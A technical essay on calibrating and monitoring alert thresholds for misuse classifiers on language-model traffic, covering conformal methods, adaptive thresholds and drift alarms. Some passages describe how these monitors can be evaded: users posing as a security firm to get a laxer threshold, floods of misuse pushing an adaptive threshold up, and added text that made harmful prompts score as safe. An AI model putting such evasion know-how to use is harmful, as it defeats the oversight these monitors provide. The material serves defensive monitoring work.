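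The same method keeps the total within budget under any shift that only reweights the listed groups, even if nobody knows in advance which groups will grow. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that users must specify the possible shifts beforehand and that the prediction sets can become large. If the traffic changes in a way the listed groups don't capture, such as the arrival of a new kind of coding agent, the guarantee no longer applies.

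### The cold start

Because a new group has no calibration cases, the formal methods stay within the alert budget by raising no alerts. A separate threshold for the group is infinite until the group has 999 calibration cases. Bhattacharyya and Barber use a common threshold and treat all scores in an unseen group as infinitely high, so if the group sends more than 0.1% of traffic, the threshold becomes infinite and the classifier stops flagging anyone. An operator who needs to catch misuse will want another method for the first few weeks.

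The simplest choice is to apply the existing pooled threshold to the new group. This guarantees nothing for that group, but a small group can add little to the total alert rate. A customer who sends 2,000 of 10 million daily conversations can add at most 0.02 percentage points, even if the classifier flags every one. The risk falls on the customer, who might find a large share of ordinary work blocked. A group with 10% of traffic can exceed the alert budget within hours, but it also provides 999 conversations for calibration in under two minutes. Its calibration set should still cover many users and several days, since the first few minutes of traffic may come from a handful of people testing the service.

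A provisional threshold with fuller review suits small customers and severe categories of misuse. For the customer with 2,000 conversations a day, reviewers might read the 20 highest-scoring ones daily, about ten times the normal budget, while the system automatically blocks only those with extreme scores. At two minutes each, the reviews take 40 minutes a day. They also produce the labels that a false-positive threshold needs most, because removing confirmed misuse from the highest scores leaves a nearly clean calibration set, as Bashari and colleagues found. The operator has to keep the scores of unreviewed conversations as well, since calibrating only on reviewed ones would push the threshold far too high.

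When alerts change what users do next, even a complete log can misrepresent how they would behave without interference. A blocked user may rephrase the request ten times or give up, and the log never contains the conversation that would have followed. The operator can avoid this with a random holdout, a share of the new group's conversations that the classifier scores but does not act on. With a tenth of 2,000 conversations a day held out, the operator has the 999 cases for a first threshold after five days and the 2,995 for 95% confidence after 15, provided that they come from different users. Misuse in the holdout gets through, however. That may be acceptable for spam, but for help with biological weapons the operator should keep blocking and accept a less representative calibration set. If alerts only send conversations to reviewers afterwards, users see no difference and the operator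 doesn't need a holdout.

These options work well in sequence. An operator can start with the pooled threshold and extra review, then use a holdout where the category permits it, and give the group its own threshold once there are enough independent cases from that group.

### Is it fair to flag every group equally often?

Separate thresholds, each calibrated on all of one group's traffic, give every group the same cap on its alert rate. This seems fair if groups differ only in vocabulary, as when a security firm's harmless questions resemble attacks. If some groups commit more misuse than others, equal alert rates treat innocent users unequally. Suppose two groups each send 100,000 conversations a day, with 10 harmful ones in group A and 100 in group B. If both groups get the same number of alerts and the classifier catches most of the harmful conversations, more harmless conversations will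 be flagged in group A than in group B.

| | Group A | Group B, same alert rate as A | Group B, same false-positive rate as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 100 | 172 |
| Harmful conversations caught | 8 | 70 | 80 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 92 | 30 | 92 |
| False-positive rate | 0.092% | 0.030% | 0.092% |

With equal alert rates, a harmless conversation in group A is three times as likely to raise an alert as one in group B, and the classifier misses ten harmful conversations in B that it would catch if B had A's false-positive rate. Equal false-positive rates protect innocent people equally in both groups, which is the stronger argument on fairness when an alert blocks an answer or counts against an account. But group B then receives 72% more alerts, and the operator needs confirmed harmless cases from both groups to set the thresholds.

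The choice matters little where misuse is much rarer than the budget, since the two rates are then nearly equal.

Separate thresholds can also weaken security. If security firms get a higher threshold because their ordinary work scores high, an attacker has a reason to claim to be a security firm. Operators should base groups on facts they can check, such as a verified contract, and not on anything a user can choose freely, such as a stated profession or the language of a prompt.

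## Can a threshold that keeps adjusting itself hold the budget?

An operator can keep up with changing traffic by recalibrating on a rolling window. Each night, the system sets the next day's conformal threshold from the last few days' scores.

A short window gives a noisy threshold, while a long one includes scores from traffic that has since changed. Suppose a service handles 10,000 independent conversations a day with an alert budget of 0.1%, and the share of traffic scoring above any high threshold grows by a relative 1% each day.

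| Window | Typical sampling error, as a share of the budget | Overshoot from old data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 32% | 1% |
| 7 days | 12% | 4% |
| 14 days | 8% | 8% |
| 30 days | 6% | 16% |
| 90 days | 3% | 52% |

A two-week window works best here. A service with 10 million conversations a day could use a window of a few hours, but a threshold set on overnight traffic might not suit the morning's users. In simulations with a 10% error target, *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) used the last 500 scores when the distribution was stable and the last 250 when it changed abruptly. Both windows are smaller than the 999-case minimum for a 0.1% budget.

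### An update after every case

Unlike a rolling window, a simple online rule gives a guarantee even while traffic keeps changing. Its only input is whether each case raised an alert. With a budget *a* and a step size *g*, the system raises the threshold by *g*(1 − *a*) after an alert and lowers it by *ga* after any other case. If *a* is 0.1% and *g* is 0.01, an alert raises the threshold by 0.00999 and every other case lowers it by 0.00001, so it takes 999 cases without an alert to offset the increase from one alert.

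To derive the cap, let *q*₁ be the starting threshold and *A* the number of alerts in the first *T* cases. Every case lowers the threshold by *ga*, and every alert also raises it by *g*. When we add up the changes, the thresholds in between cancel, which leaves

*q*ₜ₊₁ − *q*₁ = *g*(*A* − *aT*), with *t* = *T*.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't go far outside that range. At 1 or above, no score exceeds it, so it falls. Below 0, every score exceeds it, so it rises. It therefore stays between −*ga* and 1 + *g*(1 − *a*), a range of width 1 + *g*. Dividing by *gT* gives

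|*A*/*T* − *a*| ≤ (1 + *g*) / (*gT*).

With *g* = 0.01 and a million cases, the right-hand side is about 0.01 percentage points, so a budget of 0.1% gives an alert rate between 0.09% and 0.11%. The proof involves no probability and holds for any sequence of scores. It also works from any starting point, so the same limit applies to every stretch of traffic. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses this property in robotics.

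The first equation also implies that the number of alerts above the budget in any period is exactly the rise in the threshold divided by *g*. The last column of the table assumes 10 million conversations a day.

| Step size | Most extra alerts in any period | Extra alerts if the threshold rises by 0.05 | Time until the cap is within 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 101 | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| 0.0001 | 10,001 | 500 | 10 days |
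| 0.000001 | about 1 million | 50,000 | 2.7 years |

Large steps keep the alert volume close to the budget, but they make the choice of flagged cases more arbitrary. If the top 0.1% of scores all lie within 0.01 of one another, a single alert at *g* = 0.01 can raise the threshold above nearly all of them. Tied scores also make the choice arbitrary. In the earlier example where 2% of harmless cases share the top score, the online rule would flag about one in twenty of them instead of none, and which ones it flags would depend on when they arrive.

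### Adaptive conformal inference and its successors

The idea comes from *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021). The method adjusts a working error rate instead of the threshold itself, lowering the rate after an error and raising it otherwise, then uses recent scores to set the threshold for that rate. Gibbs and Candès tested it on daily stock volatility with a 10% target error rate and a rolling window of 1,250 trading days. They chose four stocks because a fixed error rate had clearly failed on them, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. On all four, the adaptive method's errors stayed within the range expected from chance.

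Their step size of 0.005 would not suit a small alert budget. Starting from a working rate of 0.1%, one alert would push the rate down to −0.4%, making the threshold infinite, and the classifier would flag nothing for about 800 cases. A step of 0.00001 avoids this, but the proven cap then comes within 0.01 percentage points of the budget only after a billion cases.

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) applies the update directly to the threshold, as in the rule above, and adds two parts from control engineering. One is a correction based on the running total of past errors, which keeps the long-run guarantee even if scores have no upper limit, so it would suit classifiers that output logits. The other is a "scorecaster", a second model that predicts the next threshold from trends and seasonal patterns. In forecasts of COVID-19 deaths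 in California with an 80% coverage target, the official ensemble's intervals missed in eight weeks out of ten during one winter wave. With the added control they missed in three, partly because the scorecaster had learned from errors in other states. An operator could use a scorecaster to anticipate differences between weekdays and weekends.

With a fixed step, the threshold never settles, even on unchanging data. *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves that it will reach levels that flag everything, and others that flag nothing, infinitely often. Flagging everything may be extremely rare, since with *g* = 0.01 and a 0.1% budget, the threshold takes 100,000 cases in a row without an alert to fall from 1 to 0. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the threshold converges to the correct one on stable data, but the guarantee is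 weaker. It only keeps the alert rate within (1 + first step)/(last step × *T*) of the budget after *T* cases. If the step shrinks from 0.01 to 0.0001 over a million cases, that allows an error of about one percentage point, ten times the budget. Small steps also make the threshold react slowly to a real change, though the operator can reset them to a larger value without losing the long-run guarantee, as long as resets are rare enough.

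*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes the need to know the size of the shift in advance. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) combines several controllers, because one that adjusts aggressively recovers quickly but oscillates, while one that adjusts slowly can stay off target for a long time.

#### A test on time series

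*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) tests an adaptive method on seven public collections of time series. The method weights each past score and keeps adjusting the weights so that recent p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With three forecasting models, the gap between the nominal and actual false-positive rate averaged 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 to 4.4 for a fixed conformal baseline.

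This is an improvement, but an error of 2.5 percentage points is 25 times a budget of 0.1%. The gap also varied widely between collections, and the researchers picked each threshold using the test labels. In simulations with gradual drift and sudden jumps, the method was better calibrated than a rolling window of 2,000 scores. None of these data resemble conversations with a language model.

### Which cap needs labels?

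The online rule can cap the alert rate without labels because whether each case triggered an alert is known immediately. Capping false positives requires labels, which tend to arrive late and mostly for flagged cases. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) gives the example of a suspicious payment, which the customer confirms or disputes after the alert.

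If the system updated only on labelled cases, nearly every harmless case it counted would be a false alarm, and the threshold would rise until the alerts stopped. A rolling calibration set of reviewed cases has the same bias.

When misuse is rare, the operator can treat every unflagged conversation as harmless, so reviewers need to label only the alerts. In the opening example, this assumption is wrong for only 20 of 9,990,000 conversations. If reviewers can't read every alert, they should read a random sample, such as a tenth, and count each false alarm in it ten times. Reading only the highest-scoring tenth would probably make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

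When misuse is more common, reviewers also need to audit a random sample of unflagged cases. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) divides each update by the probability of observing the label it uses. If reviewers label every alert and one in 1,000 other cases, an audited harmless case lowers the threshold by 1,000 × *ga*. With the earlier figures, the threshold falls by 0.01, about as much as a false alarm raises it. This correction makes the updates right on average but the threshold less steady.

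Random audits also weaken the guarantee. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives a limit of 1/(*gT*) + 1/(*pT*) on the gap between the expected long-run error rate and the target when each case gets a label with probability *p*, whatever its score. With *g* = 0.01 and one label per 1,000 harmless cases, the limit is 0.11 percentage points after a million harmless cases, which is more than the whole budget, and 0.011 percentage points after ten million.

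*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) tested random labelling on safety prompts for language models. The system sent about 5% of prompts for labelling and gave each of the others a set of possible risk categories. Adaptive conformal inference, which used every label, produced smaller sets for the same share of correct ones, but the researchers found the difference surprisingly small. Their guarantee is still too loose for a small budget, because with 32 candidate thresholds it allows a shortfall of about 2.2 percentage points after ten million cases.

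Two other studies cover cases where the system's own decisions determine which labels it sees. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, assume that the system sees the true label only if its prediction set contains it, and that the data come from one unchanging source. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops the assumption of an unchanging source.

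#### Late labels

While labels are pending, the system keeps using a threshold that it would otherwise have corrected. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) warns that the threshold can then overshoot. Wang and Simeone show that delay adds (*d* + 1)/*T* to the limit after *T* cases if every label arrives within *d* cases and the system applies each update on arrival. For a service with 10,000 harmless conversations a day, a one-day delay adds one percentage point after a million cases, which is ten times a budget of 0.1%. El Halabi and Brandt study a version in which each update starts from the working error rate used *d* cases earlier. This splits the record into *d* separate sequences and makes the proven limit about *d* times as large.

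Limited staff make the problem worse because reviewers can follow only so many open cases at once. Wang and Simeone choose at random which cases to follow and weight the results to account for the others. With five open cases at a time, delays of up to 10,000 cases and a record of a million cases, their general bound on the error is about 14 percentage points. The actual error may be far smaller, but a guarantee this loose doesn't help with a 0.1% budget. Delay can also bias the updates if difficult cases take longer to label, because the early labels then come mostly from easy cases.

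### What the long-run average hides

An operator can meet a long-run cap and still overload the reviewers for a day. With *g* = 0.0001, the system could raise 10,001 extra alerts in one morning. A quiet period beforehand makes this more likely because it lowers the threshold. El Halabi and Brandt therefore report the worst stretch of 100 or 250 predictions as well as the overall average.

As with a fixed threshold, the average alert rate hides differences between groups. A separate adaptive threshold for each group would help, but a useful guarantee would take a long time to reach for small groups. With *g* = 0.01, a customer who sends 2,000 conversations a day would need about 500 days before the guaranteed cap on their average alert rate came within 0.01 percentage points of the budget.

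#### When misuse rises tenfold

The most serious problem is that a real rise in misuse pushes the threshold up until the number of alerts returns to normal. This matters little if misuse is much rarer than the alerts the budget allows. In the opening example, ten times as many harmful conversations would add only about 720 alerts to the usual 10,000.

Suppose instead that 5,000 of 10 million daily conversations are harmful, and the number then rises to 50,000 while total traffic stays the same. Harmless scores follow a normal distribution, and harmful scores follow the same distribution shifted up by three standard deviations. The alert budget is 0.1%.

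| | Before | After, old threshold | After, adapted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts a day | 10,000 | 29,570 | 10,000 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | 7,820 | 7,790 | 520 |
| Harmful conversations flagged | 2,180 | 21,780 | 9,480 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 2,820 | 28,220 | 40,520 |
| Recall | 44% | 44% | 19% |

With the adapted threshold, the number of alerts stays the same, but recall falls by more than half and the system misses 14 times as many harmful conversations as before. With a step size of 0.01, raising the threshold by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 produces only five extra alerts. Reviewers who read the alerts would notice that 95% are now correct, up from 22%, but if the alerts only block answers automatically, nobody may notice the change.

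Under a false-positive cap, recall would stay near 44%, but the number of alerts would almost triple.

Martinez Gil and colleagues describe the same kind of adaptation as an advantage. Their detector responds to the start of an unusual stretch, then "quickly adapts to the new anomalous distribution", which reduces the number of alarms. That makes sense for a faulty machine, since one alarm is enough to send an engineer. But harmful conversations may come from many people, and an alert about the first conversation doesn't stop the others.

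Anyone who supplies a large share of the traffic can generally influence a threshold learned from it, just as a flood of traffic could move the rate-based threshold of Bridges and colleagues.

### Safeguards and their cost

When misuse rises this much, no threshold can keep both the number of alerts and recall where they were. Every safeguard therefore partly relaxes the cap on alert volume.

The most direct safeguard is an upper limit on the threshold. In the example, the old threshold is 3.16 standard deviations above the harmless average, and the adapted one is 3.88. With a limit of 3.3, the system would raise about 23,900 alerts a day and keep recall at 38%. The proof that alerts stay within budget no longer applies, because an alert can't raise a threshold already at its limit. A harmless change in traffic could also cause an overload of alerts. The operator can choose the limit by checking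 how many known harmful examples score above it.

A fixed reference threshold takes much less review work. The system keeps the old threshold and counts how many cases it would have flagged, without acting on them. In the example, that count rises to 29,570 while actual alerts stay at 10,000. The rise could come from misuse or from a harmless change in traffic, so reviewers should read a random sample of the cases that the old threshold would flag and the current one doesn't. In the example, about 63 out of 100 would be harmful, whereas almost none would be if harmless users had changed the subject. The sample uses 1% of the team's capacity.

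Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* that adaptive and fixed thresholds can use the same running sum of errors. Their test lets the sum build up as evidence that a fixed threshold has exceeded its limit. An adaptive method uses the sum to move the threshold instead, so an operator who only adapts loses that evidence.

Slow updates give people time to react. With a step size of 0.000001, the threshold rises by 0.05 only after 50,000 extra alerts, which would take more than two and a half days in the example. But the system corrects an overload of false alarms just as slowly, and the long-run guarantee takes years to become useful.

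Spare review capacity makes the other safeguards practical. A team that can read 10,000 alerts a day could set the adaptive budget at 0.08% and keep 2,000 reviews for cases that only the reference threshold flags. On ordinary days, reviewers will find less misuse in some of those cases than they would have found in the alerts those cases replaced.

To reduce the influence of large accounts, the system might count at most 50 of each customer's alerts a day when it updates the threshold. One customer's surge then can't raise everyone else's threshold by much, but alerts above the limit still need a reviewer or an automatic response. The limit also does little against misuse spread over many accounts.

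How much control over alert volume an operator should give up depends on the harm. For spam, the operator may reasonably let the threshold adapt and check the reference count once a day. For help with biological weapons, the upper limit on the threshold should be close to its current value, so that the operator handles a surge by adding reviewers instead of lowering recall.

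## How can an operator tell that a budget no longer holds?

An operator can watch the number of alerts, the distribution of all the scores, or the classifier's errors. Tracking alerts and scores requires no labels. A budget on the alert rate directly limits the number of alerts, while the distribution of scores can also reveal changes that have not yet reached the threshold. Measuring the false-positive rate or recall requires labels, but without them an operator cannot tell whether extra alerts are mistakes or whether the classifier has begun to miss misuse. A warning from any of these sources is called a drift alarm, to distinguish it from an alert on one case.

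### Counting alerts

Suppose a service handles a million cases a day with an alert budget of 0.1%, so it expects 1,000 alerts. If cases are independent and the true alert rate is exactly 0.1%, the daily count has a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. A day with 1,200 alerts is 20%, or more than six standard deviations, above the expected number. At 10,000 cases a day, the same 20% rise would have to last over three weeks before the total count was three standard deviations above the expected total.

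This test gives too many false alarms, partly because the threshold's true rate is rarely exactly 0.1%. With 99,999 calibration cases, the typical calibration error is 10% of the budget, or 100 alerts a day, so 1,200 alerts is only about 1.9 standard deviations above the budget. With 9,999 cases, the typical error is 316 alerts, and 1,200 is not unusual. Alerts also cluster by user, which makes the daily count vary more. If clustering has the same effect here as in the earlier example, where it divided the sample size by 5.9, the standard deviation of the daily count rises from 32 to 77.

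The operator can deal with both problems by using the threshold's past alert counts instead of the binomial formula. The average over the first few weeks shows the threshold's true alert rate, and the differences between one Monday and the next show how much the count normally varies. A steady 1,200 alerts a day since launch means the threshold was too low from the start. A jump from 1,000 to 1,200 suggests that the traffic has changed if it is large compared with the usual differences between Mondays.

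### Why repeated checks raise false drift alarms

A daily check that warns at three standard deviations has about a 0.13% chance of a false drift alarm each day. Over a year of independent days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%, and an operator with twenty classifiers can expect about ten false alarms in total. A weekly test at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

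GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a statistics library, simulates 50 weeks of an AI assistant whose hallucination rate stays at 28%, just under a limit of 30%. Computing a new confidence interval each week produced four false drift alarms, while a monitor designed for repeated checks produced none. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15. The weekly intervals raised their first alarm too early, in week 10, while the monitor responded only in week 38, when the weekly rate was about 55%.

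Dividing the permitted error among all future checks prevents false drift alarms. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) shows that the division makes the test much less sensitive, because it ignores how much data successive checks share.

### Betting against exchangeability

With a conformal test martingale, an operator can check after every case without this loss. The system gives each new score a conformal p-value by ranking it among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random. If the cases are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The system bets against this pattern with an imaginary wealth that starts at 1. After each case, it multiplies the wealth by a factor that depends on the p-value and averages 1 when p-values are evenly spread.

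To watch a 0.1% budget, the system can bet that the alert rate has doubled. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 2 when the p-value is at most 0.001 and by 0.998/0.999 otherwise. While traffic stays exchangeable, the average factor is 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999) = 1, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/*d* is then at most *d*, however long the monitoring lasts. With *d* = 1%, the system raises a drift alarm when the wealth reaches 100. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves the bound for any sequence of bets whose factors are at least as large for lower p-values.

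If the alert rate doubles just as the betting begins, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.00039 per case, and the drift alarm comes after some 12,000 cases, or 24 alerts. On ordinary traffic, the same bet steadily loses wealth. A day of a million such cases shrinks it by a factor of about e³⁰⁷, and later gains must make up that loss before the alarm can sound.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, solve this by dividing the initial wealth among many bettors who start at different times and hold cash until then. The total is still a fair bet, so Ville's inequality still applies. The detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and they prove that no method with the same lifetime guarantee can avoid that growth. In tests on image data and simulations, their method detected changes that came after 4,000 to 8,000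 ordinary cases two to five times faster than earlier martingales did.

A simpler method, the conformal control chart, resets the wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so losses never build up. It is a version of CUSUM, a running total long used in factories to detect small lasting changes. Its guarantee is weaker, because it only sets a minimum for the average time until a false drift alarm, and a false alarm will eventually occur.

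The table gives approximate delays for a service with a million cases a day and a pool of 30 million earlier scores.

| Method | Cases between the doubling and the drift alarm |
|---|---|
| One bettor, starting at the change | 12,000 |
| One bettor, starting a day earlier | over 800,000 |
| 8,760 bettors, one starting each hour for a year | 35,000 after the next start |
| Control chart, at least a year between false drift alarms on average | 51,000 |

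### When the reference set is frozen

Ranking each score among all earlier ones makes a change harder to detect as time passes, because the new scores join the pool and begin to look normal. If the pool in the second row of the table had held only the quiet day's million scores, the bettor would have won back less than a third of its losses before its wealth began to fall again, and the drift alarm would never have gone off.

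Comparing every new score with the same frozen calibration set breaks the condition behind Ville's inequality. Each bet has to be fair given everything seen so far, and p-values that reuse one calibration set are not independent. If the highest scores in that set happen to be low, every later batch of traffic looks suspicious. With 9,999 frozen calibration scores, the wealth from betting on a doubled rate grows in the long run whenever the threshold's true rate is above 0.144%. About 9% of calibration sets give such a threshold, so even if traffic never changes, the chance of an eventual false drift alarm is at least 9% instead of 1%.

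Liu and colleagues keep the reference frozen and charge each bet a penalty for possible error in it. Their simplest penalty allows for an error of 1.4 percentage points with 9,999 reference scores and 95% confidence, which would hide almost any change in a 0.1% alert rate. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, correct the odds instead. The *n* reference scores leave *n* + 1 places where a new score can fall. Before the *t*-th new score, the probability of a given place is

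(1 + number of earlier new scores in that place) / (*n* + *t*).

With 999 reference scores, a new score initially has a 0.1% chance of ranking above all of them. If three of the first 100 new scores do, the chance for the next score rises to 4/1,100, or 0.36%, because the reference scores were probably unusually low. Bets against these updated odds are fair, and the lifetime guarantee holds on average over calibration sets.

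Kuang and Xia also prove that a small reference set limits what any such test can detect, no matter how much new traffic it covers. If the rate of high scores rises from 0.1% to 0.15%, a test with 9,999 reference scores and a 1% false-alarm limit has at most about a 15% chance of ever detecting the increase. An operator should therefore save far more scores than it needed to set the threshold, which takes little work because the scores need no labels.

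Detection also depends on the choice of bet. In simulations, bets on scores moving up or down almost never detected a change that spread the scores out symmetrically, while bets on the extremes detected it nearly every time. This difference matters for small budgets because they are especially sensitive to a wider spread.

### A detection experiment on safety classifiers

Leong tested drift alarms on the same four safety classifiers used in the reweighting experiment. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, such as paraphrased harmful requests, public jailbreaks or prompts in Singlish. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. For any given score, each group has some share of its scores below it, and the KS statistic is the largest difference between the two groups' shares.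 Leong set the alarm level using 50 simulated streams without a change.

The experiment ran 20 random repetitions of each combination of four classifiers, five kinds of change and two window sizes, for 800 runs in total. In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised a drift alarm after the change and none on a matching stream without the change. It missed no changes, so every failure was a false alarm, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. With the 100-score window, the average detection delay was about 40 prompts. Averaged over both windows, the delay ranged from 24 prompts for one classifier on jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

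The changes were much larger than most operators would face, because the traffic went from entirely harmless prompts to almost entirely harmful ones. When Leong mixed simulated shifted scores into ordinary traffic, they had to make up 20% of the total before the monitor detected the change at least 80% of the time. A CUSUM chart reached that detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts.

Even 4% is 40 times a 0.1% budget, and the KS statistic is poorly suited to small budgets. If the share of scores above the threshold triples from 0.1% to 0.3% and nothing else changes, the KS statistic is only 0.002, far below the alarm levels of 0.187 and 0.292 in two of Leong's setups. A standard KS test would need roughly 900,000 scores in each group to detect the change, but an operator who counts alerts would see it within 10,000 cases, with about 30 alerts instead of 10.

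False drift alarms were also much more common on varied traffic. For one classifier, the share of streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless prompts came from five sources, including code and creative writing. Setting the alarm level on the same mixture brought the rate down to 2.6%. A monitor tuned on one narrow dataset would therefore keep reporting drift on traffic that is varied but has not changed.

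Monitoring a classifier's scores works worst when prompts successfully evade the classifier. Leong streamed 22 harmful prompts with added text that made one classifier score them as safe. That classifier's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the new scores resembled those of ordinary harmless prompts. Llama Guard's scores on the same prompts rose sharply, but its monitor detected the change in only 14 of 40 runs.

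Leong also tried a martingale with a frozen reference set of 500 scores and no separate tuning for each classifier. It raised false drift alarms on at most 1% of streams, compared with 2.0% to 9.5% for the KS monitor. But Leong drew the test streams from that same reference set, so the experiment could not show what happens when the set is unrepresentative.

#### Tests on whole batches

When a change has a known date, such as a product launch, the operator can compare one batch of traffic from before it with one from after. An ordinary two-sample test is valid for this if run once. Leong's batch test on embeddings detected all 120 changes as soon as it had a full window, but it also flagged up to 10% of unchanged windows. *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) tests the assumption behind reweighting, which is that inputs have changed but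 similar inputs still behave as before. Running any of these tests every day brings back the problem of repeated checks.

### Monitoring errors with labels

A change in traffic may do no harm, so Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether a classifier's error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. They compute an upper confidence limit for the error rate on reference data and a lower confidence limit for the error rate since deployment. The lower limit stays valid however often the operator checks it. The method raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than the tolerance. In a test on images of handwritten digits, all the distortions were visible to people, but only one, which moved the digit within the image, consistently raised the model's error rate by more than the tolerance. The open-source library MAPIE implements the method and documents it in *Detect harmful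 shifts with RiskMonitoring*.

To monitor a false-positive budget, reviewers need to label only the alerts, as with an adaptive threshold. Monitoring recall also requires them to label random samples of unflagged traffic.

An error rate averaged since deployment is slow to reflect late changes. If the false-positive rate stays at 0.1% for 300 days and then doubles, the average takes another 75 days to reach 0.12%, even with perfect labels. Timans and colleagues instead bet that the current error rate is above its limit, with a separate bet for each candidate threshold. They drop each threshold whose bet succeeds, and if none remain, the model itself needs an update. The false-alarm guarantee covers each threshold over time but not the choice among those that remain, so an operator who switches to the best-looking one every day needs a further correction.

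An operator with few human labels can detect drift sooner by adding labels from an LLM. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that averages the LLM's labels and then corrects for its typical error, measured on cases that people have also labelled. In one test, a question-answering model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and the method used one human label and 15 LLM labels per step. The average error rate passed its limit at step 280. The method raised a drift alarm at about step 500, a modest improvement on step 530 with human labels alone. The alarm came earlier when better LLMs did the labelling, at about step 450 with GPT-4.1. The tests allowed false drift alarms with a probability of up to 25%.

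Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks when to request labels if people can check only a small share of cases. If every 100th case is labelled, a change that begins just after one label goes unexamined for 99 cases. Cao proves that any rule for requesting labels based only on past labels has this kind of delay. A change in the inputs can end the wait by triggering intensive labelling, but the drift alarm still depends only on the labels.

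Cao tested this on census data with models trained in California, at labelling budgets of 0.2% to 1%. When the inputs changed and errors rose, the best of three label-only rules took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long as the input trigger to detect the change. When errors rose without any change in the inputs, the trigger missed all 500 changes in one test, and a combination of both kinds of rule missed 49. The trigger also reacts to harmless changes. On data from Washington, DC, where the income model made fewer errors than in California, the trigger requested more than 99.7% of labels. A team with a fixed number of reviewers would need a hard daily limit on these requests.

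With a 0.1% false-positive budget, confirming that the false-positive rate has doubled takes about 12,000 cases, so waiting 99 cases for the next label adds little to the delay.

### After a drift alarm

The operator should first check for technical causes, such as a new classifier version, an update to the monitored model or a logging fault. If there are none, the operator should find which customers, languages or products the extra alerts come from and read a random sample of those alerts. If most of the sample is misuse, the operator should add reviewers or act against the accounts involved instead of raising the threshold. If most of it is harmless, the operator needs a new threshold.

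The alarm is evidence that current traffic differs from the old calibration set, but it does not show how high harmless or ordinary cases now score, so it cannot supply a new threshold. The operator has to collect new calibration cases, which may take a small service weeks. Until then, the operator can treat the changed traffic like a new group of users, with a provisional threshold and extra review but no guarantee.

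The new calibration set should come from traffic after the drift alarm. The cases that triggered the alarm contain an unusually large number of high scores, or it would not have gone off when it did. Including them would tend to push the new threshold too high and reduce recall.

Traffic may also keep changing after the alarm, as it might between the first and second weeks of a product launch. The operator should therefore restart the monitor when recalibrating the threshold, and expect to recalibrate again. Each restart brings a new chance of a false drift alarm. With *d* = 1% and monthly restarts, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year can reach about 12% for each classifier.
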